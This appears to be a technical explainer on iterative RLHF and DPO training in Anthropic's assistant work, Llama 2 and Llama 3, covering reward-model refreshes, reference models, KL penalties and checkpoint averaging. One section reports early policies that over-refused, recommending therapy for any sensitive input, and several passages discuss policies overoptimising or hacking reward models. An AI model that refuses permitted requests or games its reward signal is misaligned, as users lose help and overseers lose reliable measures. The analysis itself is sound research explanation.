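In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two 52B policies for helpfulness only, with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons. The other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three datasets, for about the same total. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model. Unlike in the headline comparison discussed in the opening section, more data or better settings can't explain this result. The researchers conclude that online training works.

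That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning or weekly loop. The gain could have come largely from that data, and there was no third run on equal parts of base and rejection-sampling data to check. The prompts for reinforcement learning also differed, because each run took them from its own comparisons and added some written by a model. There was also only one pair of runs. The experiment does support the claim that, for the same number of labels, comparisons of better responses are more useful than comparisons of the initial model's responses. A later section covers simulated tests in which researchers could retrain reward models repeatedly under controlled conditions.

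The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers expect that quality probably improved over time. They note that this complicates judging online training, since the online comparisons came last and may have had better labels. However, Anthropic discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. In the controlled comparison, these changes affect the training labels but not the final verdict, because the crowdworkers judged the two policies side by side.

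Stiennon and colleagues checked for this kind of change by including, in most batches, comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. Neither source changed, so any shift in how often labellers chose one over the other would have come from the labellers. The rate stayed roughly constant. Such a check matters more for Anthropic's data because the labels were noisier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with an estimated 73% in Stiennon and colleagues' training data.

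### Predicted and measured gains

Crowdworkers' choices showed that the online policies improved a great deal during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. An appendix to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes much of this gap to something other than overoptimisation, the obvious explanation.

During training, the researchers used a reward model to score each snapshot of the policy on held-out prompts, and these scores gave an optimistic prediction of its improvement. The predicted gains were considerably smaller when they applied the same reward model to the conversations in which crowdworkers had compared the snapshots. On a held-out prompt, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the snapshots wrote the assistant's side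 from the first turn.

A second possible cause is the size of the scores. If snapshot C scores 2 points above snapshot B, and B scores 2 points above A, each step corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons. Adding the gaps implies that C beats A 98% of the time, which may be too high even if both steps are right, because people's preferences need not add up along a single scale. To test this, the researchers used the reward model only to pick a winner in each of the crowdworkers' comparisons and computed Elo ratings from those picks, but the result hardly changed.

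The rest of the gap between predicted and real gains arose because the reward model and the crowdworkers ranked responses differently, which a refresh could in principle correct. Such a gap doesn't by itself mean that developers who watch the reward during training need new comparisons, since some of it may go away if they evaluate on fresh conversations with the current policy.

The final models still showed signs of overoptimisation. The researchers hired professional writers to compose ideal responses. Crowdworkers preferred the final helpful and harmless policy's responses to the writers' only 56% of the time, but the reward model typically scored the policies' responses higher than the writers'. The researchers say this may be largely because the policies had overfitted to the reward model.

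Weekly rounds also make reward scores unreliable to compare across weeks, because each new reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. A policy that averages 3 points in week four is not necessarily better than one that averaged 2 in week three. Anthropic corrected for this with mean removal. The researchers ran each reward model on the same held-out set of several thousand samples and subtracted its average score there from all its scores. They say that different sections of the paper may have used different held-out sets, so readers should not compare absolute scores between plots.

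Subtracting the mean corrects the zero point of the scores but not their scale. A more confident reward model spreads its scores further apart, so its policy will appear to have gained more. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* corrects both by scaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses. In most pipelines the scale also affects training, because doubling all the scores is equivalent to halving the KL penalty coefficient, λ. Anthropic set λ to 0.001, so rescaling the scores would have made almost no difference to its policies.

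### Overoptimised harmlessness

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the usual range.

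A refresh with more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much here, because a flat refusal is enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt and is easy for a model to learn. Anthropic's data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful, and beyond the first turn the data contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The reward model learned what to avoid but had little basis for preferring a good explanation to a refusal.

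The five online weeks added no red-teaming comparisons, so they could not fix this problem. Anthropic partly dealt with it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. On held-out harmlessness comparisons, the final online policy did not seem to get better during training at giving the less harmful response a higher probability, and the researchers suspect this was because of the large share of helpfulness prompts. For future data, they recommended having crowdworkers choose the best response to a harmful request, so that a model could learn to explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

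## Llama 2's five RLHF versions

Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat models in five successive RLHF versions, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in detail how they collected comparisons and updated their reward models. They say much less about which weights each version started from and which model served as the reference once they added PPO, and their account doesn't settle either question.

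### Fourteen weekly batches

The researchers first fine-tuned the pretrained model on 27,540 written examples. They stopped there because samples from the SFT model were often as good as the annotators' answers. Thomas Scialom, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, said on the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that he had meant to buy another 100,000 written answers and only a few comparisons. He changed his mind a few weeks into the project, when the model was writing better answers than the annotators most of the time. People who can't write a good haiku can still tell which of two is better, so comparisons can train a model to write better than its annotators.

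For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. The responses came from two model variants, and the researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much a model's samples differ. The annotator rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Annotators received separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and for safety they tried to provoke unsafe responses.

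Comparisons arrived in weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

The batches grew because Meta took on more annotators, who also worked faster with practice. As a result, the last seven batches contain 80% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on all the batches learned mostly from the later models' responses, even without reweighting. By contrast, Anthropic's online comparisons were a small share of its data.

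The comparison examples also nearly doubled in length, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to deliberately collecting more multi-turn conversations. Their figures don't support this very well, since the number of turns per dialogue was about the same at the end as at the start, while responses grew by 63%. Harder prompts could explain the longer responses, and so could reward models that scored longer responses higher, but the researchers don't separate the two.

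Annotators also found the choices harder over the weeks. The share of pairs they rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. The researchers attribute this to the models improving, so that annotators were choosing between two good answers. They had also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Each new batch therefore had both newer responses and harder prompts, so if a refresh helped, either could be the reason.

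### Refreshing two reward models

Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest models before each new version to prevent reward-model mismatch. They cite earlier work on this problem but don't measure it in their own models. According to Lambert, the need to collect comparisons on the current model's own responses is still one of the two main challenges with preference data. Meta collected fourteen batches of comparisons for five versions, so it could update its reward models more often than its policies, but the researchers don't say which batches went into which version.

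Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might do badly at both. Both reward models started from chat-model checkpoints so that they would share the chat model's learned information. Otherwise, the chat model might produce claims that the reward model can't assess, and training could end up rewarding hallucinations. The paper doesn't identify the checkpoints, so later reward models may have started from newer chat models or from the same one each time.

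The training loss was the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin m:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

The margin depends on the annotator's rating. In one variant it is 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs, so the reward model has to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the preference is clearer. Adding this margin raised average accuracy on the helpfulness test set only from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margins raised accuracy a little further on the clearest pairs but lowered it on the closest.

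Accuracy depended far more on how close the two responses were. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of the closest pairs. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to track a reward model through several rounds, because it also depends on the mix of ratings. On a batch with equal shares of the four ratings, this model would score 66%. On a later batch with shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, in that order, the same model would score 62%.

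Meta also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It first used them while its own data was scarce. The researchers kept them later because they saw no harm from them and thought responses from other models might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. In the final mixture, the helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data plus an equal amount from its safety data and the public sets. The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

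### V1 to V3: rejection sampling alone

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers drew K responses to each prompt from the most recent model and scored them with the best reward model available at the time. V1 presumably learned from the SFT model's samples, V2 from V1's, and V3 from V2's.

Because the fine-tuning loss has no KL term, what holds the policy in place is the model that produces the samples and the weights from which fine-tuning starts. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected responses perfectly, the starting weights would make no difference, and the distance moved would depend only on K. Assuming no two responses tie, choosing the best of K moves a policy this far from the model that produced the samples:

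KL = log K − (K − 1)/K

That comes to 1.4 nats for K = 10 and 3.6 nats for K = 100. Touvron and colleagues plot rewards for up to 100 samples but don't say what K they used for training.

Sampling from the latest version makes these movements add up. The best of 10 samples from a model that already produces the best of 10 is the best of 100 from the original. With an unchanged reward model, three versions would amount to choosing the best of 1,000 from the SFT model, which is 5.9 nats away from it. If Meta had always sampled from the SFT model, every version would have stayed within 1.4 nats of it. The choice of sampler therefore has much the same effect on drift as the choice of reference under a KL penalty, and sampling from the latest version resembles using a moving reference. In practice, fine-tuning doesn't reproduce its data perfectly, so the starting weights matter too.

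Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples at this stage. Meta fine-tuned its 7B, 13B and 34B models on the 70B model's selected responses, which distils the large model's behaviour into the smaller ones. A small model's starting weights were therefore its only link to its own earlier behaviour. The researchers left analysis of this distillation's effects to future work. Meta later carried data across model generations in a similar way. According to Scialom's interview with Latent Space, Meta started Llama 3's post-training with responses from Llama 2's last round and used almost no human-written answers.

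### V3 and the rhyming poems

Although the models kept improving overall, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. The researchers noticed this by reading samples, and it is the only example they give of a regression in "some capabilities". From V4 on, they added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

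The Llama 2 paper does not explain why V3 regressed, and suggests forgetting as a topic for further research. Even a slight bias in selection could cause such a regression. Suppose 40% of the SFT model's poems rhyme well, each selection is made from two samples (K = 2), and a poem that rhymes well beats one that doesn't 40% of the time, perhaps because forced rhymes make it less clear. If each version reproduces the poems selected for it, V1 rhymes well 35% of the time, V2 31% and V3 26%. V4 would fall to 23% if it learned only from V3's samples. Training it on equal shares of the selected poems from all four samplers (the SFT model, V1, V2 and V3) would give 29%.

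In this example, the old samples reverse only part of the decline, because the reward model still slightly prefers poems that don't rhyme. A full recovery would also need a better reward model or a selection that favoured the old rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues don't say whether they rescored old samples with newer reward models, or what share of the data was old samples.

The episode is reasonable evidence that learning only from the latest model's samples can make a model lose skills, but weaker evidence that bringing back older samples fixes the problem. V4 also had newer reward models and more prompts, and after V3 the researchers added Ghost Attention, a technique that alters the fine-tuning data so that the model keeps following an instruction over many turns. Any of these changes might have helped with the rhymes. The paper reports no run of V4 without the old samples, which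 would have shown how much they contributed.

### Which weights each version started from

The clearest statement about starting weights comes from the *Llama 2* discussion page on Hugging Face, which reproduces answers from two of the paper's authors, Louis Martin and Kevin Stone. Martin explains that the team sampled responses to the whole dataset from a single checkpoint, then fine-tuned "the checkpoint" once on the best of them. Taken literally, this means V3 began with V2's weights. But he was answering a question about whether Meta updated the model after each batch of prompts, so he may not have chosen his words with the starting weights in mind.

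A remark in the paper's passage on sampling temperature suggests otherwise. The researchers note that RLHF changes the best temperature over a constant number of steps for each model, "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". This could mean that Meta trained every version afresh, as Anthropic did with its weekly policies, or it could describe only the models compared in the temperature analysis.

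Even if every version did start afresh, "base model" could mean either pretrained Llama 2 or the SFT model. The paper often uses the term for pretrained Llama 2, but in a figure about safety prompts it seems to mean a chat model without the added prompt, so the SFT reading is possible here. A separate experiment on the amount of safety data gives some support to the pretrained reading. In it, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2 for two epochs on about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and up to 0.1 million safety samples, and they describe this as varying the data in the RLHF stage. They don't say that the main versions used the same procedure.

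The answer affects how to interpret the rhyming problem. If V3 continued from V2, successive rounds of fine-tuning could have damaged the skill in the weights. If V3 started afresh, it could not have inherited such damage, so the decline in rhyming would have to come from the selected samples and the training on them. V1 and V2 would then have influenced V3 only through the data, which would make the old samples an especially natural remedy.

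### PPO in the later versions

After V4, Meta combined rejection sampling with PPO, running PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an analysis of the release, likewise describes a stage of rejection sampling followed by one that combines it with PPO. The paper's phrase "until RLHF (V4)" doesn't make clear whether V4 itself had a PPO stage. V5 did, since the paper labels its latest model "RLHF-V5 with PPO".

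The researchers saw less difference between PPO and rejection sampling than one might expect. Within a run, PPO samples from a policy that changes after every update, whereas rejection sampling draws all its responses from one fixed model. Over several versions, however, rejection sampling also switches to newer models, but in larger steps.

The PPO reward combined the two reward models. The safety score counted if the researchers had tagged the prompt as risky or if the score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score counted otherwise. The researchers then whitened the result, which normally means rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1, and subtracted the penalty:

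reward = whitened score − β · KL( π ‖ π_0 )

Llama 2 uses a β of 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Because the scores are whitened, β is measured in standard deviations of the score per nat, so these values aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.001. Moving 100 nats from π_0 lowers the reward by one standard deviation in the smaller models and half of one in the larger. Whitening also keeps the meaning of β roughly the same after a refresh.

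Both the penalty and early stopping restrained the policy. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations with 512 responses each, and the researchers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At about 330 seconds per iteration, training the 70B model would take about 18 to 37 hours. The researchers say they found the penalty useful for stability and for reducing reward hacking, but they don't report a run without it or the KL that their policies reached.

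### The unnamed reference

Touvron and colleagues call π_0 only "the original policy". Three models could fit:

| π_0 might be | Reason to think so | KL when PPO starts | What the penalty restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejection-sampling checkpoint | PPO starts from it, so it is the original policy of that run | Zero | Movement during PPO |
| The SFT model | Meta says it follows the scheme of Stiennon and colleagues, who used a supervised model | Whatever rejection sampling built up | All movement since SFT |
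| Pretrained Llama 2 | The paper describes "the pretrained language model" as the policy that PPO optimises | Whatever SFT and rejection sampling built up | All movement since pretraining |

In answers on the *Llama 2* discussion page, Stone mentions computing "initial policy logprobs" during PPO. The phrase most easily fits the rejection-sampling checkpoint, but it could also refer to the SFT model. Comparison with Stiennon and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because in their runs the supervised model was both the starting checkpoint and the reference. The pretrained model seems the least likely of the three. The same paragraph uses "pretrained" for the model PPO starts from, but that checkpoint had already been through rejection sampling, so the wording may be loose.

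The papers and replies also don't show whether the reference moved between versions. If PPO ran only in V5, there was only one PPO reference, so it couldn't have moved. If PPO also ran in V4, the reference moved if π_0 was each version's own rejection-sampling checkpoint, and stayed fixed if π_0 was the SFT model both times. Llama 2 therefore can't serve as an example of either approach. For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO.

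### A shift in the best temperature

The remark about the base model comes from an analysis of how RLHF changes a model's samples. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a temperature of 1.25 changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15. At each of several temperatures, the researchers drew up to 100 samples per prompt from an SFT model and an RLHF model, and recorded the highest reward. RLHF shifted the temperature that gave the highest reward, which was between 1.2 and 1.3 for the RLHF model when drawing 10 to 100 samples.

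A higher temperature restores some of the variety that RLHF removes. Rejection sampling depends on that variety, since choosing the best of K identical responses teaches the model nothing. Touvron and colleagues conclude that developers with a limited compute budget need to readjust the temperature as the versions progress. Stone says the team kept it at 1 for PPO, and that he saw no gain from other sampling settings in a few small experiments.

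The loss of variety depended on the type of prompt. The researchers drew 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the responses overlapped. Over successive versions, responses to factual prompts became nearly the same at every temperature, while responses to creative prompts still grew more varied as the temperature rose. Consistency is harmless when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of a country, so a drop in overall variety doesn't necessarily indicate harmful drift. Twenty prompts are also too few to draw strong conclusions about particular skills such as rhyming.

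### Checking for overoptimisation

For each version, the researchers trained several candidates and chose among them using the latest reward models' scores, with human evaluation only for major versions. This saves money, but choosing by score also mildly optimises against the reward model. To check that the scores still matched human judgement, they asked three annotators to rate responses on a seven-point scale, and found that average reward-model scores rose with the ratings.

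They also scored their models with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of open-source preference datasets. As in Anthropic's test with two reward models, a growing gap between the scores would have suggested overoptimisation. They saw no growing gap and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped to prevent one. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by training a policy for equally long against a fixed reward model. The second reward model could also share mistakes with the ones used for RLHF, as Anthropic's two could with each other, because Meta had trained those on open-source comparisons too.

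The researchers also checked each new model against the previous one by sampling from both in the next weekly batch of comparisons. Annotators' choices then showed which was better on fresh prompts, without extra labeling. This is a good test of overall quality, but it would probably miss the loss of a narrow skill unless many of the prompts called for it. That may be why the researchers found the rhyming problem by reading samples.

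Comparisons with ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 version) show how much the verdict depended on the judge:

| Judge | Result for Llama 2-Chat | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | Above 50% on both helpfulness and safety after V3 | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness |
| GPT-4 | Above 60% for the latest version, but a smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave it | The same |
| Human raters | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses for the 70B model | Over 4,000, helpfulness only |

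Without the ties, the human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat 53% of the time. Meta had trained the policies to score well on its own reward models, so Touvron and colleagues expected those models to favour the policies most and added GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. Some of the gap between the reward models' win rates and GPT-4's is probably due to overoptimisation, but some may be due to noise in GPT-4's choices, which pulls a win rate towards 50%. On Meta's helpfulness test set, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model.

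The human result isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from different prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning. It also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Llama 2-Chat's share of wins was 36% when ChatGPT had the same system prompt, and rose to 44% when the researchers removed that prompt from ChatGPT and repeated the evaluation.

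## Llama 3's rounds of DPO

In each round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta trained a new model from pretrained weights, so earlier rounds influenced it only through its training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for the text models, which have up to 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers preferred DPO to reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO, which they consider less stable and harder to scale. They tried PPO again and report that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but they give no scores for the comparison.

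### One round

After each round, annotators compared responses from the newest models and rated their preferences on a four-level scale, as they had for Llama 2. They could now also improve the response they chose by editing it or asking the model to revise it. The researchers trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings, which left out the close pairs that Llama 2's reward model had ranked least accurately. An edited response counts as better than the chosen one, so some prompts have three ranked responses.

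A round then went through these steps:

| Step | Starting checkpoint | Data | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pretrained model | All preference data so far | Llama 2's loss without the margin |
| Rejection sampling | None (no training); usually samples from the previous round's best model | Annotators' prompts | Best of K, with K usually 10 to 30 |
| SFT | Pretrained model | The selected samples, synthetic examples and a little human-curated data | Learning rate 10⁻⁵, 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models |
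| DPO | The round's SFT model | Mainly the latest preference batches | Learning rate 10⁻⁵, β = 0.1, likelihood term with coefficient 0.2 |

At the reward-model, SFT and DPO steps, the researchers also averaged the weights of models from several runs.

Each round trains the reward model first, so the newest one selects the samples for SFT. DPO does not use the reward model in its loss and trains directly on the annotators' choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes Llama 3's pairs as labelled by a reward model, but in Meta's account people ranked them. Using the reward model only to select samples gives the policy less opportunity to exploit it than PPO does. By the best-of-K formula from the previous section, choosing among 10 to 30 samples moves a policy only 1.4 to 2.4 nats from the model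 that generated them.

The researchers say they restricted DPO to recent batches because the responses in them are closer to what the current policy writes. DPO changes the probabilities of particular responses, so the model learns little about the responses it would write now from an old pair it would no longer write. For the reward model, they say only that they followed Llama 2 in using all the batches. Old comparisons still contain valid judgements about which response is better, and a larger, more varied set should help a model that has to score many kinds of response.

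Using all the data also has a drawback, according to Ackermann and colleagues. A reward model that can't represent human judgement exactly will fit best where its training data is densest. If most of that data comes from old policies, the model will be less accurate on the current policy's responses than it could be, and even unlimited data of the same kind won't fix that. They propose giving more weight to comparisons between responses the current policy is likely to produce. Meta's researchers describe no such weighting for Llama 3.

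### Where each round starts

Each round of Llama 3's post-training appears to have started from the pretrained model rather than the last round's weights. Meta's researchers write that they fine-tune "the pre-trained language model" at the SFT stage. The best models from one round generated responses for the next round's comparisons and SFT examples, so RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* is right about the data when it describes them as seeding the next round. But secondary accounts like this one can give the impression that the weights carried over too. The Meta researchers' passage on code also describes each round as building on the previous one, but explains that the improved model generates better synthetic data.

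The pretrained model may have changed between rounds. Meta trained a multilingual version by branching off the main pretraining run, and used it to collect annotations until pretraining finished, so at least some of the preference data dates from before the final pretrained model existed. In the chapter on images, the researchers mention a change of pretrained model as a reason for discarding old comparisons. Starting each round from a pretrained model makes such a change easy, because developers can train a new base model on existing data but can't as easily transfer the previous policy's weight changes to it. But it also means repeating the full SFT stage every round.

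### A reference rebuilt from data

The chapter on text post-training gives β but doesn't name the reference model. Each round probably used its own SFT model. The researchers say they "further train our SFT models" with DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference whenever it is available. In the chapter on images, Meta's researchers contrast a moving reference with "always freezing" it, which suggests that they normally froze the model DPO started from. Keeping a single SFT model from round one would fit the text less well, and that model would be an odd reference if the pretrained model later changed.

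Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model as the reference because it wrote the responses in the comparisons. This reason applies only loosely to Llama 3, where models from previous rounds wrote the responses. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses. Llama 3's SFT model is closer to this substitute, since much of its training data consists of the best responses from the previous round's models, including responses to the annotators' prompts.

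If this reading is right, Llama 3's reference was a new model that partly imitated the last policy, rather than a fixed model or a copy of that policy. If SFT had reproduced the selected samples perfectly and used no other data, the theory of a moving reference would apply, and errors in old reward models would accumulate from round to round. The actual SFT data was much more mixed. It included over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, for instance, and the researchers adjusted the mixture in every round. Some accumulation is therefore likely, but the published details aren't enough to calculate how much.

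One advantage of rebuilding the reference from data instead of copying weights is that developers can edit the data. In early rounds, the researchers noticed that the data had too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. They wrote rules to remove or modify such examples, and rebalanced the share that contained phrases like "I'm sorry". If 30 of every 100 samples from the last policy contain a needless apology, deleting 20 of those 30 leaves 10 in 80. An SFT model that matches the edited data would then apologise needlessly 12.5% of the time, while a reference copied from the last policy would still do so 30% of the time.

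A skill missing from the SFT data can disappear from the reference, much as Llama 2's V3 got worse at rhyming after learning only from the latest samples. When the Llama 3 researchers ran SFT on short examples alone, the model lost much of the long-document ability it had gained in pretraining. They got the best balance between short and long tasks when long synthetic examples made up 0.1% of the SFT data. However, DPO on short examples alone didn't harm long-document performance as long as the SFT model already handled long documents well. The researchers suspect this is because DPO took fewer steps than SFT. The result also fits the idea that DPO largely preserves what its reference can do, but they didn't test whether the reference or the smaller number of steps was responsible.

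A model's own output can also be a poor source of training data. In early experiments on code, training the 405B model on its own output didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse. So the researchers ran its solutions through parsers, code checkers and unit tests, asked it to fix any failures, and kept only the dialogues that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The checks added information that the model couldn't get from its own output alone.

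### Two changes to the DPO loss

Meta's researchers changed the standard DPO loss in two ways. First, they left formatting tokens out of the loss for both the chosen and the rejected response. In Llama 3, these are the header tokens that start each message and the termination token that ends it. When the researchers included them, some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. They hypothesize that, because both responses contain these tokens, the loss was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once. These effects wouldn't cancel exactly, because the text before the termination token differs between the responses, so a model could become too likely or too unlikely to end its answer.

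The second change adds a likelihood term that rewards the model directly for assigning a high probability to the chosen response:

Loss = DPO loss − 0.2 · log π(y⁺|x)

DPO needs such a term because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is now 148 times less likely to write the chosen response. The lost probability has gone to other responses that may never have been compared with either. The likelihood term penalises making the chosen response less likely. Meta's researchers say it also helps the model keep the right format, which presumably matters more once the DPO loss ignores formatting tokens.

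The Llama 3 team took the added term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which tested it by training Llama 2's 70B chat model on school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions with correct final answers (the chosen ones) with solutions whose answers were wrong. The original model solved 55.6% of the test problems. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8%, and one round with the added term, on the same pairs, raised it to 73.1%. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less probable during training. Their probability fell most when DPO started from a model already fine-tuned on those solutions, which is the case most like Llama 3's.

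Pang and colleagues' results also show why fine-tuning on good responses alone is not enough. It raised the probability of the rejected solutions too, almost to that of the chosen ones, and reached only 65.2% accuracy. Four rounds with the combined loss raised accuracy to 81.6%, with the last round adding half a point. Unlike Meta, they used the previous round's model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference.

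However, a falling probability for the chosen response isn't always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) reports a DPO variant that improved even though both responses in its pairs became less probable, though the paper still adds a likelihood term for stability over several rounds. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the combined loss worked better than plain DPO in its own setting, with a reference frozen at the start of training.

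The effect of the 0.2 coefficient depends on whether the log-probability is divided by the length of the response. Pang and colleagues divide it and use a coefficient of 1. Meta's researchers call their term "similar" but don't say whether they divide. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens. With division, the likelihood term's push on an average chosen response is only about 1% as strong as DPO's at the start of training, and the two become equal only when the model already favours the chosen response by odds of about 140 to 1. Without division, the likelihood term is four times as strong as DPO from the first step. Division seems more likely, given that Pang and colleagues do it. Even a weak likelihood term may matter, because DPO's pushes on the chosen and rejected responses partly cancel when the responses are similar, while nothing opposes the likelihood term.

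### Averaging checkpoints

At each stage of a round, the researchers trained several models with different data or settings and averaged their weights. If they averaged the SFT models before DPO, as the paper's wording suggests, the DPO reference was that averaged model rather than the product of a single run.

Averaging keeps what the runs have in common and shrinks what differs between them. Each SFT model's weights are the pretrained weights plus a change shared by all the runs and a change specific to that run. Averaging four runs preserves the shared change, but if the specific changes are unrelated, their average is only half as large as a typical one. Averaging should therefore make the reference less dependent on an unlucky choice of data or learning rate. It can't remove a mistake common to all the runs, such as a habit that appears in every version of the data.

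Averaging after DPO also tends to bring the policy back towards the reference. If two runs move equally far from the same SFT model in perpendicular directions, their average is 71% as far from it as either run. The KL divergence logged in either run would then probably overstate how far the final policy had moved. The next round's training data comes from the averaged policy, so the effect carries over to the next reference.

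"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" doesn't say how many text models Meta averaged or how much averaging helped. It gives more detail for images, where Meta trained models on random subsets of the data with various learning rates, ranked them, and averaged the best few. The averaged models consistently beat the best single model, and the results were less sensitive to the training settings.

### A moving reference for images

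The image experiments are the only part of Llama 3's training for which Meta's researchers say explicitly how the reference moved. To let the model process images, they connected an image encoder to the language model through extra layers, called an adapter. They trained the encoder and adapter in stages, including SFT and DPO. During SFT, they froze the language model's weights to preserve its performance on text, and they describe DPO, too, as training the vision adapters.

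The comparisons came from a pool of recent models that the researchers updated weekly. They kept only recent batches for DPO and dropped any that had become too unlike the current policy's output. They also trained a separate reward model for images and added a penalty on the square of its scores to stop them from drifting. Anthropic had instead corrected its scores afterwards.

Instead of always freezing the reference during DPO, the researchers updated it every k steps as an exponential moving average of the policy. They describe the update in words. The usual formula is:

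θ_ref ← (1 − w) · θ_ref + w · θ, every k steps

Here θ is the policy's weights, θ_ref is the reference's weights, and w is the share taken from the policy. Setting w to 0 freezes the reference, and setting it to 1 replaces the reference with the policy at every update. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two methods, one that partially updates the reference at every step and one that fully replaces it at intervals. Meta's version makes partial updates at intervals.

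If the policy stopped changing, each update would multiply the gap between policy and reference by 1 − w. If the policy instead keeps moving steadily in one direction, the reference eventually trails it by k/w steps of training. The following settings are illustrations, since Meta published neither w nor k:

| w | k | Steps to halve the gap if the policy stops | Eventual lag behind a steadily moving policy | Share of the policy's movement that the reference has followed after 1,000 steps |
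|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 70 | 100 steps | 91% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 700 | 1,000 steps | 41% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 690 | 1,000 steps | 37% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 6,930 | 10,000 steps | 5% |

In a run of 1,000 steps, the first setting makes the reference roughly a copy of the policy from 100 steps earlier, so the reference does little to keep the policy near the SFT model. The last setting keeps the reference almost frozen. Meta's phrase "exponential moving average" could describe either setting or anything between them.

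According to the researchers, the moving reference helped the model "learn more from the data" and led to better results in human evaluations. This may be because moving the reference can increase the gradient on pairs the model has already learned. Suppose the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen by 20 relative to the reference. At β = 0.1, DPO scales that pair's gradient by 0.12. If the reference then moves far enough to halve the rise to 10, the factor goes up to 0.27, and the model learns more from the pair. The drawback, as with resets on the same data, is that training counts the same comparisons more than once, including any that annotators got wrong.

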